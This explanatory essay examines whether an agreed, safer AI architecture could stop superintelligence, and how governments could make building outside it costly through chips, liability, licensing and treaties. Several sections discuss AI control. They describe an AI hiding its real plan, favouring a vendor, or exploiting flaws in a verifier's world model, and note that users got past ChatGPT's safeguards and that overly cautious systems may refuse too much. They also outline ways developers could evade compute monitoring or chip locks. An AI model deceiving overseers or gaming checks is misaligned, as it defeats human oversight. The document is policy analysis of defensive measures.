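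In a later post for the blog Computer Architecture Today, Google DeepMind researchers Amir Yazdanbakhsh and Jan Wassenberg describe a feedback loop in chip design in more detail. They focus on matrix multiplication, in which a computer multiplies large grids of numbers. Neural networks do an enormous amount of it, so companies design AI chips to do it quickly. Researchers then prefer methods that consist mostly of matrix multiplication. As those methods become dominant, companies build even more specialised chips. Software reinforces the loop, because programmers have spent decades improving the tools for this kind of calculation. Someone whose idea needs a different operation may find that no suitable chip exists, and that no company will make one until people are using the idea.

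Yazdanbakhsh and Wassenberg also give the case against calling this a lottery. The AI scientist Rich Sutton argues that the methods that make the best use of growing computing power win in the end. On that view, deep learning earned its position, and a common type of chip speeds up progress for everyone. Neither side measures how much harder it has become to pursue an unusual idea.

Even if the loop is as strong as the two researchers fear, it would do little to keep developers on an agreed architecture. An ordinary transformer and a model with recurrent depth, which reuses its layers, both rely heavily on matrix multiplication, and the same chips can run both. Today's hardware makes it expensive to abandon deep learning as a whole, but not to switch from a safer kind of deep learning to a more dangerous one, unless governments deliberately restrict what chips can do or who can buy them.

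A better algorithm can also overturn a hardware advantage very quickly. Yazdanbakhsh and Wassenberg mention the kD tree, a method for finding the items in a collection that are most similar to a given one. It sped up that task by roughly as much as four decades of chip improvements, which they put at a factor of 30,000. In the worked example, B improved steadily and needed eight years to gain 40 units. A breakthrough like this might let it gain them all at once.

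Coding agents, AI systems that carry out programming tasks over many steps, could also create path dependence. Schieferdecker (2026) argues in *When Digitalization Transforms Itself* that as AI takes over more software development, control over the tools and knowledge needed to produce software matters more, and new path dependencies appear. Agents rely on written specifications, tests, records of earlier work and company guidelines, and they produce more of these as they work. A company that had spent years building such material around one kind of AI system might find much of it useless with another.

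But the same agents could make it cheaper to leave an architecture. Schieferdecker expects AI to lower the cost of producing software, and an agent that can write, test and revise code could also adapt a company's existing programs to a new architecture. Work that would once have taken a team of engineers a year might then take much less time. Schieferdecker does not measure either effect, so coding agents are weak support for premise 1 until somebody does.

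### Producing lock-in on purpose

Companies have established standards deliberately. Suppliers agreed on a common format before they sold the first compact discs, because they expected one format to dominate and did not want to fight over it. They did the same with DVDs. Buyers were happy too, since their discs would work in any player.

Makers of home video recorders competed to set the standard format from the mid-1970s to the mid-1980s. JVC shared its VHS format with several large competitors, and the group quickly built a lot of manufacturing capacity. Sony promoted Betamax without major partners, and its smaller cassette could not at first hold a whole American football game. VHS took the lead, and when video rental shops became popular, they stocked more films in the format that more customers owned. Sony eventually gave up. Cusumano and colleagues, whose study Puffert summarises, conclude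 that deliberate strategy created the lead and increasing returns then protected it. Liebowitz and Margolis put more weight on the longer playing time, which would mean that VHS won mostly because people liked it better.

So lock-in can be partly planned, at least when most of the people involved want a common standard anyway. Arthur's model cannot show how far planning could go, because it assumes that nobody owns or promotes either technology. He left strategic behaviour for later research. The reactor case involved a great deal of government planning, but the Navy wanted a reliable submarine and the government wanted a power station. Neither was trying to stop engineers from building something more powerful.

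None of these cases shows anyone using a standard to prevent a much more capable successor. The companies behind VHS never tried to do that. They wanted people to buy more and better video equipment, and many of them sold DVD players when the DVD arrived.

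## Which AI architectures could serve as the agreed one?

No published design clearly does everything premise 2 requires. The designs with the strongest safety guarantees would not limit how capable developers could make AI. The one major proposal that rules out superintelligence restricts what companies can build but doesn't include a design for them to share.

An agreed architecture would have to be useful enough for companies and governments to accept it. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), the plan for a publicly funded British research programme, suggests that rivals might agree to run superhuman AI only inside systems with safety guarantees if those systems provided more than 5% of the value of unconstrained AI and the restriction could end within 15 years. These figures come from a simplified game-theoretic model in which everyone can eventually use superhuman AI freely. A permanent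 restriction would not offer that reward, so the architecture would probably have to provide a larger share of the value.

Members would also need a way to check that others were complying, preferably without learning their secrets. The design must not become superintelligent when developers enlarge its parts or connect many of them. A design that kept superintelligence perfectly obedient would greatly advance AI safety, but it would not prevent superintelligence.

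### Drexler's open agency

An open agency splits a large task among separate AI systems, so that the system that proposes a plan does not also approve it or carry it out. In *The Open Agency Model*, Drexler recommends this for jobs such as building a factory or developing a drug. A person describes the goal, budget and deadline. Several models propose different plans, and other models criticise and compare them. People use these assessments to choose a plan. Specialised systems then carry it out in small steps while others monitor the results, so people can change the plan along the way.

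To arrange a holiday this way, one model would suggest itineraries, a second would check them for tight connections and hidden fees, the traveller would choose one, and a third model would book the tickets. If the first model secretly favoured one airline, its suggestions would still have to get past the second model, and it could not book anything itself. A single agent might hide its real plan in its internal calculations, whereas Drexler would reject any poorly explained plan.

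Critics are most useful when they make different mistakes. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) calculate that if two safeguards each fail once in 1,000 cases, and fail independently, both will fail only once in a million. But two copies of the same model would probably miss the same flaw, so the combined rate could stay close to one in 1,000. An agreement that put everybody on one design could make independent critics harder to find.

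Companies could adopt an open agency fairly easily, because many people already ask AI for options and then choose one. But it would cost more to run. A commenter on Drexler's post guessed that it would take 10 to 20 times as much hardware as a single model, but thought companies accountable for mistakes would pay for the lower risk. Inspectors could read the records of proposals, objections and approvals, although a company might also run an undeclared system outside the rules.

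An open agency would not prevent superintelligence. Drexler says that dividing the work does not limit the competence of each system, and that "arbitrarily-capable models" could fill any of the roles. Members would therefore need a separate limit on capability. They would also need to write a technical standard, because the open agency is still just a description of roles and relationships.

### Open Agency Architecture and Safeguarded AI

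David Dalrymple, who writes online as davidad, took the name and many of the broad ideas from Drexler and added mathematical proof. In *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI* (December 2022), he proposed that people should prove what an AI system will do before they let it act.

The approach has three main components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, a specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier checks a proof that the AI will meet the specification. For an AI controlling an electricity grid, for example, the world model would cover how power flows, how equipment breaks and how demand changes with the weather. The specification would set a maximum risk. One of Dalrymple's sample specifications requires less than a 1 in 10,000 chance that the AI harms someone who would have been unharmed if it had done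 nothing.

Ordinary testing cannot provide such a guarantee, because testers can try only a finite number of situations, whereas a proof can cover every situation the world model allows. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for several months, yet users got around its safeguards within a day of its release.

Nobody knows exactly how the world works, so Dalrymple would use many world models and judge a plan by the worst result. Suppose a plan's risk of harm is 1 in 100,000, 1 in 20,000 and 1 in 5,000 in three models of the grid. The plan would fail because the risk in the third model is above the limit, even though the average, about 1 in 11,500, is within it.

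In the 2022 version, AI systems would draft the world model from scientific data and help people state what they wanted. Another system would look for a compromise among the parties, who would review the plan before anyone used it. An AI trained inside the world model would then direct many narrower systems. All of these AIs would have time limits, which Dalrymple hopes would also help avoid lock-in. Kolly and Segerie, in *Davidad’s Bold Plan for Alignment*, suggest a week for the AI in charge and a minute for each of the others. People would have no shutdown button, but a system would lose reward if it kept running past its limit.

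Kolly and Segerie say the world model would be one of the most ambitious scientific projects in history, though Dalrymple believed it would cost less than the Large Hadron Collider. The specification might be easier to write. Dalrymple compares it to knowing that music below 80 decibels is safe for the ears, which doesn't require understanding music. The best verification methods have improved from handling about a hundred artificial neurons in 2017 to a million in 2022, but the leading AI models are far larger.

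Kolly and Segerie also warn that the major laboratories would have to stop building larger models for at least a year while the work went on. The world might therefore need an agreement to restrain AI before this architecture was ready.

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has backed the successor, Safeguarded AI, with £59 million. The original aim was to build a "gatekeeper", which would let an AI act only after checking a proof that it was safe, and to persuade the world to use powerful AI only in this way. Dalrymple would have kept some of the models in the process at roughly human level and let others become strongly superhuman. The plan was close to an agreed architecture, but a temporary one, because he hoped the guarded systems would eventually protect humanity well enough to make it safe to release superhuman agents.

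ARIA has since dropped much of this plan. In November 2025 it ended its search for a team to train AI systems for the gatekeeper and moved the £18 million for that work to verification tools. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that he would probably have rejected every applicant, because he now expected general commercial models to gain many of the necessary skills anyway. Mint's *‘We will be outcompeted’* reported that by January 2026 he thought the science of making advanced AI reliable was unlikely to arrive in time, given the economic pressure.

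Dalrymple has since moved to an advisory role. The new director, Nora Ammann, judged in a revised plan from May 2026, also titled *Safeguarded AI*, that a timely international consensus on gatekeepers had become less likely. ARIA's programme page, *Safeguarded AI*, adds that rapid progress has disproved the hope that companies might not make high-risk AI openly available. The programme now focuses on verification tools and cybersecurity, and will end in 2027.

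This counts against premise 2, because the people who came closest to building an agreed architecture no longer expect the world to agree on it in time. But they changed course because of the speed of AI progress and the state of international politics, not because they found that gatekeepers cannot work.

### Proof-carrying AI

In *Provably safe systems* (2023), Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro argue that every powerful AI system should carry a proof that it is safe, and that computers should not run any system without one. The proposal builds on proof-carrying code, an idea from the computer scientist George Necula's 1998 thesis. A program comes with a mathematical proof that it obeys certain rules, and the computer checks the proof before running the program, so the user does not have to trust whoever wrote it.

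Such a proof can be extremely hard to find but easy to check, much as a sudoku takes longer to solve than to check. A complete proof checker for Metamath, a language for formal mathematics, takes only 300 lines of Python. People could therefore let an AI they distrust write both the program and the proof, as long as it does not write the checker.

The finished systems would mostly be ordinary software rather than neural networks, which Tegmark and Omohundro think are too messy to verify. Developers would train a neural network to discover how to do something, use AI to turn what it had learned into software with a proof, and run only the software. In his November 2025 talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark compares this to having a brilliant scientist write down a new method for flying a rocket instead of putting the scientist at the controls.

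In the same talk, Tegmark reported that when a person supplied the specification, AI systems successfully wrote both code and proof for 82% of tasks in Dafny, a programming language made for verification. The success rate was 44% in Rust, a common language for secure software, and 27% in Lean, a language for formal proofs. On the easier task of proving that existing code met its specification, success had risen from 68% to 96% in a year. A failed attempt wastes time but is not dangerous, because the checker rejects it.

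Those figures are a year old, and AI has become much better at mathematics since. In November 2026 Google DeepMind used an AI system called AlphaProof Code to verify several security guarantees of the protocol behind the messaging app Signal. UA.News' *Google DeepMind formally verifies part of Signal protocol* reported that the project took four weeks. When the researchers tried older versions with known flaws, the system identified the flaws and showed that no proof was possible. The project covered only parts of the protocol, and people still gave input and reviewed the work at key stages.

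Proof-carrying AI would be the easiest of these designs for outsiders to check. It would also be very useful for jobs with a clear definition of success, such as keeping intruders out of a computer. It is much less clear what anyone would prove about an AI that advises patients or negotiates contracts.

A larger problem is that the proposal might not stop developers from building superintelligence. Tegmark and Omohundro concede that an AI may have to reach the level of AGI before it can turn all its knowledge into code. Some researchers think that would be too late. Tegmark and Omohundro hope that a second AI could extract the knowledge by studying the first one's neural network. Tegmark also conjectures that more intelligent networks will be able to express a larger share of what they know as code. If so, developers would have a reason to build the most intelligent networks they could. A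 laboratory might release only verified software and still have a superintelligence on its own computers. A strict rule about hardware could stop the laboratory from training one, but it would also limit what the software could learn from.

A proof could in principle show that a program stays within a limit on capability. A limit on the amount of computation it uses is easy to state formally, but nobody has a comparable formula for "is not superintelligent". A program that met the computation limit might also become more dangerous when connected to other programs.

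### Aguirre's triple limit

In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) allows tool AI to have high autonomy, generality or intelligence, or two of these with enough care, but not all three. Here autonomy means independence of action, generality means breadth and adaptability, and intelligence means competence at cognitive tasks. AlphaGo, for example, plays the board game Go better than any human but does nothing else. A bot that bids in auctions is autonomous but neither general nor especially intelligent.

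This is the only one of the four main proposals that is meant to stop superintelligence from existing, at least until humanity decides to build it. It would still allow some very capable systems, such as DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins and used about one hundred-thousandth of the computation that went into GPT-4. Aguirre expects that under a cap on computation, developers might use half their allowance on general training and half on a narrower group of tasks. The resulting system could be superhuman at those tasks and close to human level at most others.

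The limit would be harder to check than to state. Inspectors can count computation, but autonomy and generality are matters of degree, and Aguirre describes his categories as points on continuous spectra. The developer of an AI that ran a hospital's staffing, purchasing and patient records might consider it narrow when everyone else considered it general. Under Aguirre's liability scheme, a great deal of money would depend on how the AI was classified.

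The three properties are also hard to separate. Aguirre concedes in Keep the Future Human that increasing one a lot tends to increase the others. Even for a seemingly narrow task like driving, a car needs to know a lot about the world to be reliable in every situation. An extremely capable general model may also be easy to turn into an agent. Aguirre suggests training models with little ability to plan ahead, or "oracles" that avoid questions about what to do. Either restriction would make the systems less useful to people who want help with a plan.

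AI companies are moving away from Aguirre's proposed limit. When he wrote in March 2025, autonomy lagged behind the other two properties, but companies were already calling 2025 the "year of the agent". In May 2026, Ammann cited a test in which Claude Opus 4.6, a general-purpose model, rebuilt a 16,000-line software package without help, a job estimated to take a human engineer 2 to 17 weeks. Each such advance increases what companies would have to give up if they accepted the limit.

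### The Gaia Network

*Gaia Network*, a proposal from December 2023, describes something like the web, but made of models instead of pages. The network would spread by being useful, without waiting for an international agreement. A farmer might publish a model of how one field responds to rain, and an insurer could combine it with models of the climate and crop prices. If there were several models of the same thing, users would choose whichever predicted best. A common unit of account would measure how much each contribution had improved the predictions, so that people could be paid for knowledge.

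The network's designers rely on a feedback loop in which useful models attract more contributors, who make the models more useful. These increasing returns, which Arthur's theory describes, might make the network more likely to be adopted than a committee's specification. But the main evidence so far is a 2023 prototype for decisions about farming and land use. The proposal also doesn't limit capability. Its designers expect that dangerous AI would be harder to hide if much of the economy used the network, but a company could use it every day while building superintelligence elsewhere.

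### Will tools become agents?

People may keep turning tools into agents because agents perform better, as the pseudonymous writer Gwern argued in the 2016 essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. An agent can act without waiting for a person. It may also learn better, because it can choose what information to look for, what experiment to try next and how to use its computing power. A company that insisted on tools would then lose customers to one that sold agents.

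The disadvantage of supervision grows as AI gets faster. Suppose a job has 60 steps and a person takes 10 minutes to approve each one. An AI that needs two minutes a step would finish in two hours alone and 12 hours with approvals, which is six times as long. A later AI that needs only 10 seconds a step would finish in 10 minutes alone and 10 hours and 10 minutes with approvals, which is 61 times as long.

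Drexler accepts that a single agent may be best for tasks that need quick decisions, such as driving. He argues that in large projects, planning, management, reporting and auditing are different jobs, and that merging them into one opaque system would have serious drawbacks and little benefit. Human organisations divide work this way partly because no employee has the time or skill to do everything, a limit that a sufficiently capable AI might not have.

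Comments on Drexler's post show how supervision could weaken. One reader objected that human decisions would make an open agency too slow to compete with a hostile AI, but withdrew the objection after another replied that AI systems could do most of the evaluation by predicting what people would prefer. That makes the open agency faster, but only by taking people out of most of the decisions.

Aguirre argues instead that a modular system that people can understand might take more engineering than one enormous neural network, but that a cap on computation would rule out the enormous network and make the safer design the practical one. This could work, but it makes premise 2 depend on premise 3, because the architecture would be competitive only while governments blocked the alternative.

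Dalrymple had planned to use part of Safeguarded AI to try to show, in a simulation of a complex system, that an AI controller with a safety proof could outperform controllers without one. ARIA cancelled that part, so there is still little evidence about how much performance people would sacrifice.

### Do the proofs apply to the real world?

A proof covers only what is in the world model. An AI proven never to overload a power line in the model might still black out a city because the model left out hackers. The *Gaia Network* proposal warns that oversimplified formal guarantees can make people falsely certain.

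A more intelligent AI could make the problem worse. When it searches for a plan that passes the verifier, it may find one that passes only because of a mistake in the model. A commenter on the davidad post raised this difficulty while summarising the plan, and could only hope that the proof would apply to reality. Shallow Review's *Guaranteed-Safe AI* notes that the approach also requires solving the ontology problem, which is roughly how to match the concepts in a model to things in the world. If a model counted only physical injury as harm, for example, the verifier might approve a plan that ruined thousands of people financially.

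Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a world model should include every future effect that matters to the specification, and should overestimate the dangers where possible. If engineers are unsure whether a cable can withstand 90 or 100 degrees, the model should use 90. Caution can also make the model simpler. Kolly and Segerie argue that it would not need the most advanced physics, because a cautious AI would avoid interfering with physics experiments. But each cautious assumption also rules out some safe plans, so a very reliable AI might refuse too much to be worth using.

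Ammann would add monitoring while the system runs. If a cable's temperature did not match the model's predictions, the system would alert its operators. This could catch some errors before they did much harm, though not a disaster that happened in seconds.

Proofs have the best record in computing, where they model exact instructions. In HACMS, an American military research programme, verified software withstood sustained attacks by expert testers on real machines, including a manned helicopter. Proofs may therefore be more useful for enforcing an agreement than for controlling a general assistant. They could help secure the software that approves programs, records computation or limits what an AI can access.

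Even a perfect proof would help other countries only if they knew it described the system actually in use. A government could show inspectors a proof for one program while secretly running another. Ammann lists this as an open problem.

### Can limited parts add up to superintelligence?

A group of limited AI systems can do things that none of them can do alone. Suppose one narrow system designs molecules, another orders materials and a third operates laboratory robots. If somebody connects them and adds a general model that chooses what to investigate, the group can run a research programme by itself.

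Aguirre's own definitions make this a serious problem for the triple limit. Aguirre describes full AGI as having the combined intelligence of a large collection of top experts, and an obvious way to build that is to combine narrow expert systems. If each of 20 models were superhuman in a different field and close to human in the rest, all 20 might be legal, but together they could outperform people at nearly everything.

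Aguirre replies that people would keep strict control of the combined system. The parts might work faster if they communicated in their own code, but Aguirre would keep their messages understandable to people, much as a single model's reasoning can be kept readable. These measures would make a combined system safer but would not stop it from becoming superintelligent, because superintelligence depends on what a system can do, not on whether it obeys.

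Testing every combination of services is also impractical. Ten services can form 1,013 different groups of two or more, and 20 can form more than a million, without counting the different ways to connect them. Customers create further combinations when they write software that calls a model repeatedly, and Dalrymple notes that safety tests cannot cover all of these.

An agreement could instead set limits for the whole system. Aguirre's cap on computation already works like this, because it counts all the computation behind an output, however many models were involved. Members could also limit how many steps a group of systems may take before a person must approve the next one. But the computation cap would need regular tightening as methods improved, and customers might split a job among several companies, none of which could see all of it.

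The most plausible agreed architecture would therefore apply Aguirre's limits to whole systems, divide the work inside them as Drexler suggests, and use proofs to secure the parts that enforce the limits. Members would have to give up highly capable general agents that work without supervision. Whether they would accept this depends on how much of those agents' value supervised systems could provide, which no one has measured.

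## How could development outside the architecture be made costly?

A developer will leave the agreed architecture if it expects to gain more by leaving than leaving costs. Suppose a project costs K inside the architecture and m times as much outside it. Inspectors have a probability p of catching an outside developer, who then pays a penalty F. If G is the extra amount the developer expects to gain by building outside, it leaves when

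G > (m − 1)K + pF

Suppose development inside the architecture costs $2 billion (K), development outside costs three times as much (m), and a developer who leaves has a 50% chance (p) of paying a $10 billion penalty (F). Leaving then adds $4 billion in development costs and $5 billion in expected penalties, for a total of $9 billion. That would deter a company that expects to gain $6 billion by leaving, but not a state that expects to gain $50 billion. To deter the state, other governments would have to raise the penalty above $92 billion or make outside development more than 23.5 times as expensive as inside development.

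A fine deters developers only if they think they might be caught, so detection matters as much as punishment. The fine or tax must also be higher for development outside the architecture than inside it. A $1 billion tax on every large AI project would not keep developers inside, because they would pay it either way.

The rule is crude, because a government that fears losing a war will not think of G as a sum of money, and a year's delay could eliminate most of G if a rival finished first. But the rule helps show what each policy would change.

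### Chips and data centres

Controls on chips raise m, because an outside developer has to pay smugglers or use worse hardware. They also raise p, because a large data centre is hard to hide. Such controls are practical only because so few companies make the best chips. According to Scher and colleagues, TSMC has about 90% of the market for the most advanced processors, ASML is the only maker of the machines that print them, and two or three companies dominate the market for the fast memory they need. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that high-end AI chips made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced, or one in 400,000. Officials could therefore track them without burdening manufacturers that use other chips, such as makers of cars and washing machines.

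Much of this is possible now. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates the readiness of 20 ways to govern AI through hardware. Governments can restrict exports and inspect data centres, and cloud companies can refuse to serve a customer. Ansari cites an assessment that American export controls have mostly succeeded in slowing the spread of the best chips, although some buyers get round them through third countries.

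Cloud companies could also report suspicious customers. They already keep billing records of how many chips each customer uses, for how long, and how much power and network capacity the chips use. Researchers have trained software to recognise AI training from such records with 95% accuracy, but nobody has systematically tested it on customers who disguise their work. The software also can't tell whether a customer is training a design inside or outside the agreed architecture. Inspectors would need to see the code to find out.

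A developer can also split a job into pieces too small to attract attention. Ansari cites a calculation by the research organisation RAND that a company could have hidden the training of BLOOM, a language model released in 2022, as 58 separate runs. Startups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters on computers scattered across continents, using ordinary internet connections. It is unclear whether models trained in these ways can keep up with the leading ones, but if they can, p will fall.

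Chip controls can also reduce their own effectiveness. In a game-theoretic model that Ansari describes, very strict export controls can push the excluded country to develop its own chips faster. For that country, m would be high for some years and then drop, and the governments that imposed the controls would have lost their influence over its suppliers.

### Chips that run only approved programs

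Chips could be designed to work properly only while they hold a valid cryptographic licence, a scheme O'Gara and colleagues call offline licensing. In one design, engineers would spread thousands of small security blocks across the chip, each controlling some essential circuits. Every block has an allowance that runs down as the chip computes. When the allowance reaches zero, the circuits start to produce errors, and the owner has to get a new licence. The blocks would take up little room, since ten thousand of them, with 40,000 transistors each, would add only 0.5% to the 80 billion transistors in a chip such as Nvidia's H100.

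This could raise m enormously. In a milder scheme from RAND, a chip whose licence had expired would run at 1% of its normal speed, so an outside developer would need 100 of them to match one licensed chip. If chips accounted for half of the $2 billion project, it would cost $101 billion outside the architecture, and so even the state that expected to gain $50 billion would stay inside.

A licence could also depend on where the chip is. Trusted servers would send the chip a cryptographic challenge and time its reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds cannot be more than 1,500 kilometres away. Ansari reports an estimate that a few dozen servers would be enough, and that the system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years.

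It is much harder to make a chip enforce a particular architecture. Counting operations shows how much computing a developer has done, but not what the developer was building. To enforce an architecture, the chip would have to check the program itself, perhaps along with a proof that the program was safe. One proposal would put a second processor in a tamper-proof case beside each AI chip to monitor everything that went in and out and record which training methods the developer used. Its designers are confident that some version is feasible, but say that early versions may be less secure. The H100 already has a sealed area that can prove what code it has run. But in April 2026, Ansari wrote that this feature did not yet work across many chips at once, and developers train leading models on thousands of chips.

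The best mechanisms are years away. Ansari cites an estimate that chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop full on-chip metering, and that it would take another four years for enough of the new chips to come into use, for a total of five and a half to eight years. Scher and colleagues hope that engineers could instead retrofit existing chips in one or two years, once governments had developed the technology and knew where the chips were.

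Owners would also try to break the locks. Ansari expects most companies to look for software flaws, which existing protections can largely deal with. A well-funded criminal group might disturb a chip's voltage as it checks its licence. A state could rewire the circuits with a beam of ions, but doing this to thousands of chips would be extremely expensive. It would do better to plant a weakness in the design or at the factory, which would affect every chip in the production run. Ansari therefore thinks governments should aim for chips that show evidence of tampering rather than unbreakable ones. This would mainly raise p, because a state that unlocked its chips would risk being caught at the next inspection.

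Many governments would object to chips that another country could turn off. One suggestion is to require a majority of a group of countries to approve each licence, which would also make it harder for any one of them to abuse this control. No one has worked out such a system in detail.

### Liability

Aguirre's liability plan relies on the expected penalty, pF, where p is the chance that an AI system does harm and a court makes its developer pay, and F is the amount. Applied to an agreed architecture, the plan would hold developers outside it strictly liable for harm, while developers inside it would be liable only for negligence.

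Suppose a system has a 10% chance of causing $20 billion of damage. Its developer would expect to pay $2 billion outside the architecture, but only $500 million inside it if victims could prove carelessness in a quarter of cases. Liability would therefore make development outside the architecture $1.5 billion more expensive than development inside it. That is useful, but not enough to deter a developer who expects to gain $50 billion.

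Governments could introduce stricter liability quickly. In Keep the Future Human, Aguirre points out that developers are already liable for damage they cause, so legislators could clarify the rules for the most dangerous systems without waiting for detailed standards. A developer could avoid the stricter liability by presenting a safety case, a documented argument that its system is safe enough. Following an agreed architecture could be one way to make that case.

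The threat of liability is weakest for the worst disasters. A startup with $1 billion cannot pay for $100 billion of damage, so it has little reason to care about the other $99 billion. Making its business partners liable too would make more money available for damages, and Aguirre would add personal criminal liability in some cases. But neither would deter a secret military project, and nobody could sue after a catastrophe that destroyed the courts. A developer who is sure that its system is safe will also see little risk of being held liable, even if everyone else disagrees. Aguirre accepts that liability is not the right way to prevent large-scale harm and wants regulators to take over much of the job.

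Politicians and companies disagree about whether developers who follow the rules should face less liability. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlines principles for American AI legislation. Under his plan, companies would remain liable for harm even if they had met every new safety requirement, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). This would give them a reason to do more than the minimum, but it would also remove the difference in liability between developers who follow an agreed standard and those who do not, which Aguirre's method depends on.

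### Licences and access to markets

Governments can also ban outside developers from selling their systems, or refuse to buy from them. Both measures lower G, because the developer makes less money from its AI. Fines for breaking the ban add to F.

The European Union's AI Act favours companies that follow official European standards but doesn't require them to do so. A company that follows one is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers. A company that uses its own method has to show that the method is good enough. In the leaving rule, this slightly raises the company's m, mostly through the cost of lawyers, tests and paperwork.

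The Act has stricter rules for the largest general-purpose models. It presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ operations, and the developer then has to assess and reduce the dangers and report serious incidents. The maximum fine for breaking the rules on general-purpose models is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €50 billion could be fined €1.5 billion. Regulators can also order a company to withdraw a model from the European market, which might cost it more. If a company expected to make $40 billion from a model, a quarter of it in Europe, a withdrawal would cost it $10 billion.

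These incentives are real, but the Act does not require companies to use a particular design. Its standards cover areas such as risk management, testing and documentation, so a developer could comply while building almost any kind of AI. To support an agreed architecture, European legislators would have to write a standard describing the permitted design, then make it hard for any other design to win approval.

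Even then, market access rules would not reach every developer. The Act exempts systems for purely military, defence or national security purposes. A company might also build a powerful model and use it only for its own research, perhaps in a country with looser rules. Ansari describes how a developer could train a very large model, never release it, and use it to teach a smaller one that stays below the threshold. Regulators might not notice, because the Act relies on companies to report how much computing they use, and European officials have no independent technical way to check the figures.

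Licensing can restrain developers only if officials have the power to refuse. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises an American framework built around compulsory government tests before release. The testers could not block a model, and if they missed a deadline, the developer could release it anyway. An understaffed agency would therefore hold back almost nobody. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from If Anyone Builds It, has a milder version of the same problem. A training run would count as approved if officials did not respond within 30 days, though they could extend the deadline. Aguirre would require developers of the most capable systems to show that their systems were safe before building them, so a slow regulator would delay the project instead of letting it through.

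### Shared tools and data

Members of an agreement could share training data, software and safety tests, and keep outsiders from using them. If this halved the cost of an inside project in the example from $2 billion to $1 billion, while an outside project still cost $6 billion, the extra cost of leaving would rise from $4 billion to $5 billion. This way of raising the barrier is appealing because it makes members better off.

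But people can copy software and data. If an outside developer stole the shared tools and cut its costs to $3 billion, the extra cost of leaving would fall to $2 billion, which is less than if the members had never shared anything. An outsider may not even need to steal the tools, because it can ask a member's AI model huge numbers of questions and train its own model on the answers, a technique called distillation. InfoCom reports that Amodei wants tougher measures against distillation and better protection for companies' models and secret algorithms. His aim is to preserve the American lead over China, but members of a shared architecture would need similar protection.

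Members could make their tools harder to copy by running them on their own computers and giving each other remote access. They could then cut off a member who left, though this would be less effective if that member had already copied the tools.

Physical goods are easier to withhold. In the treaty by Scher and colleagues, only member countries could own or operate AI chips that might lead to superintelligence if unsupervised. Members could normally sell chips to one another but not to outsiders. A country that wanted modern data centres would therefore have a good reason to join, whatever it thought about the danger of superintelligence.

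### A treaty that relies on penalties

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit, drafted the treaty in November 2025. It is a version of the strategy that relies mostly on force and prohibition. Governments would try to make outside development impossible for most people, rather than unprofitable, and would threaten anyone who attempted it.

The treaty would ban any training run above 10²⁴ operations, a thousandth of Aguirre's cap. Developers had already passed that limit. Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about three times as many operations. People could keep using older models, but could not give them more than 10²³ operations of further training. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need approval, and anyone could carry out smaller ones without it.

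Owners would have to place any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s in a declared facility within 120 days. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few hobbyists. With that many chips, a developer could reach 10²² operations in about a week but would need two years to reach 10²⁴. The developer could therefore do a little unapproved training in secret, but training that the treaty bans outright would be very slow.

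The treaty comes close to setting an agreed architecture for training runs that need approval. A technical body would keep a list of permitted methods, including model designs, training algorithms and ways of preparing data. Developers would hand over their code and give officials access to their data. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing, and they would stop any run that used a method not on the list.

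But members could not do much to improve the permitted methods. The treaty would restrict research that made general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, along with work on better AI chips and on training across scattered computers. Members could not fund, publish or teach the research it banned completely. Scher and colleagues think these limits are necessary because better methods keep reducing how much computing a dangerous system needs. They would allow research on specific uses, such as medical diagnosis, and the technical body could permit larger training runs for things like self-driving cars. A country would give up far more under this treaty than under a shared architecture whose members kept developing the design.

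Checking on researchers would be harder than counting chips. Officials would interview people who had worked on restricted topics, track their employment and place auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, few enough for intelligence agencies to follow many of them. But a small group with ordinary computers might still develop a new approach unnoticed. The treaty would therefore offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families.

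Countries could also ask to inspect a suspicious site, and the host would have to let inspectors in within 24 hours. However, the treaty's executive council would have to approve each inspection unanimously, and at first its only members would be the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own territory. Each would still have its spies and satellites, but p would be lower for the two countries most able to build superintelligence. The earlier draft from If Anyone Builds It avoids this problem with a council of 15 countries that could order an inspection by majority vote, but the great powers might be less willing to sign a treaty that didn't let them veto inspections.

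Penalties would start with measures such as sanctions and visa bans. As a last resort, members could sabotage a project with cyberattacks, seize its chips or bomb its data centres, and the other members would agree not to retaliate. A country could leave the treaty with a year's notice, but it would have to give up its large groups of chips or make them permanently unusable. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that even harsh penalties sometimes fail. North Korea left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons despite international sanctions.

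Scher and colleagues thought the treaty would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it immediately, but that governments did not yet have the political will. It would now be harder to enforce. The draft lets people keep running existing models, partly because in August 2025 those models did not seem able to contribute much to building superintelligence. AI companies now use their models to help develop the next ones, so inspectors would have to check what existing models were working on as well as whether anyone was training a new one. Scher and colleagues expected that to require much more intrusive monitoring.

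### The law in late 2026

No American law comes close to this treaty. Federal AI legislation had largely stalled as of the end of November 2026, according to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026). That could change in January 2027, when the Democrats take control of Congress, although the White House may resist new rules.

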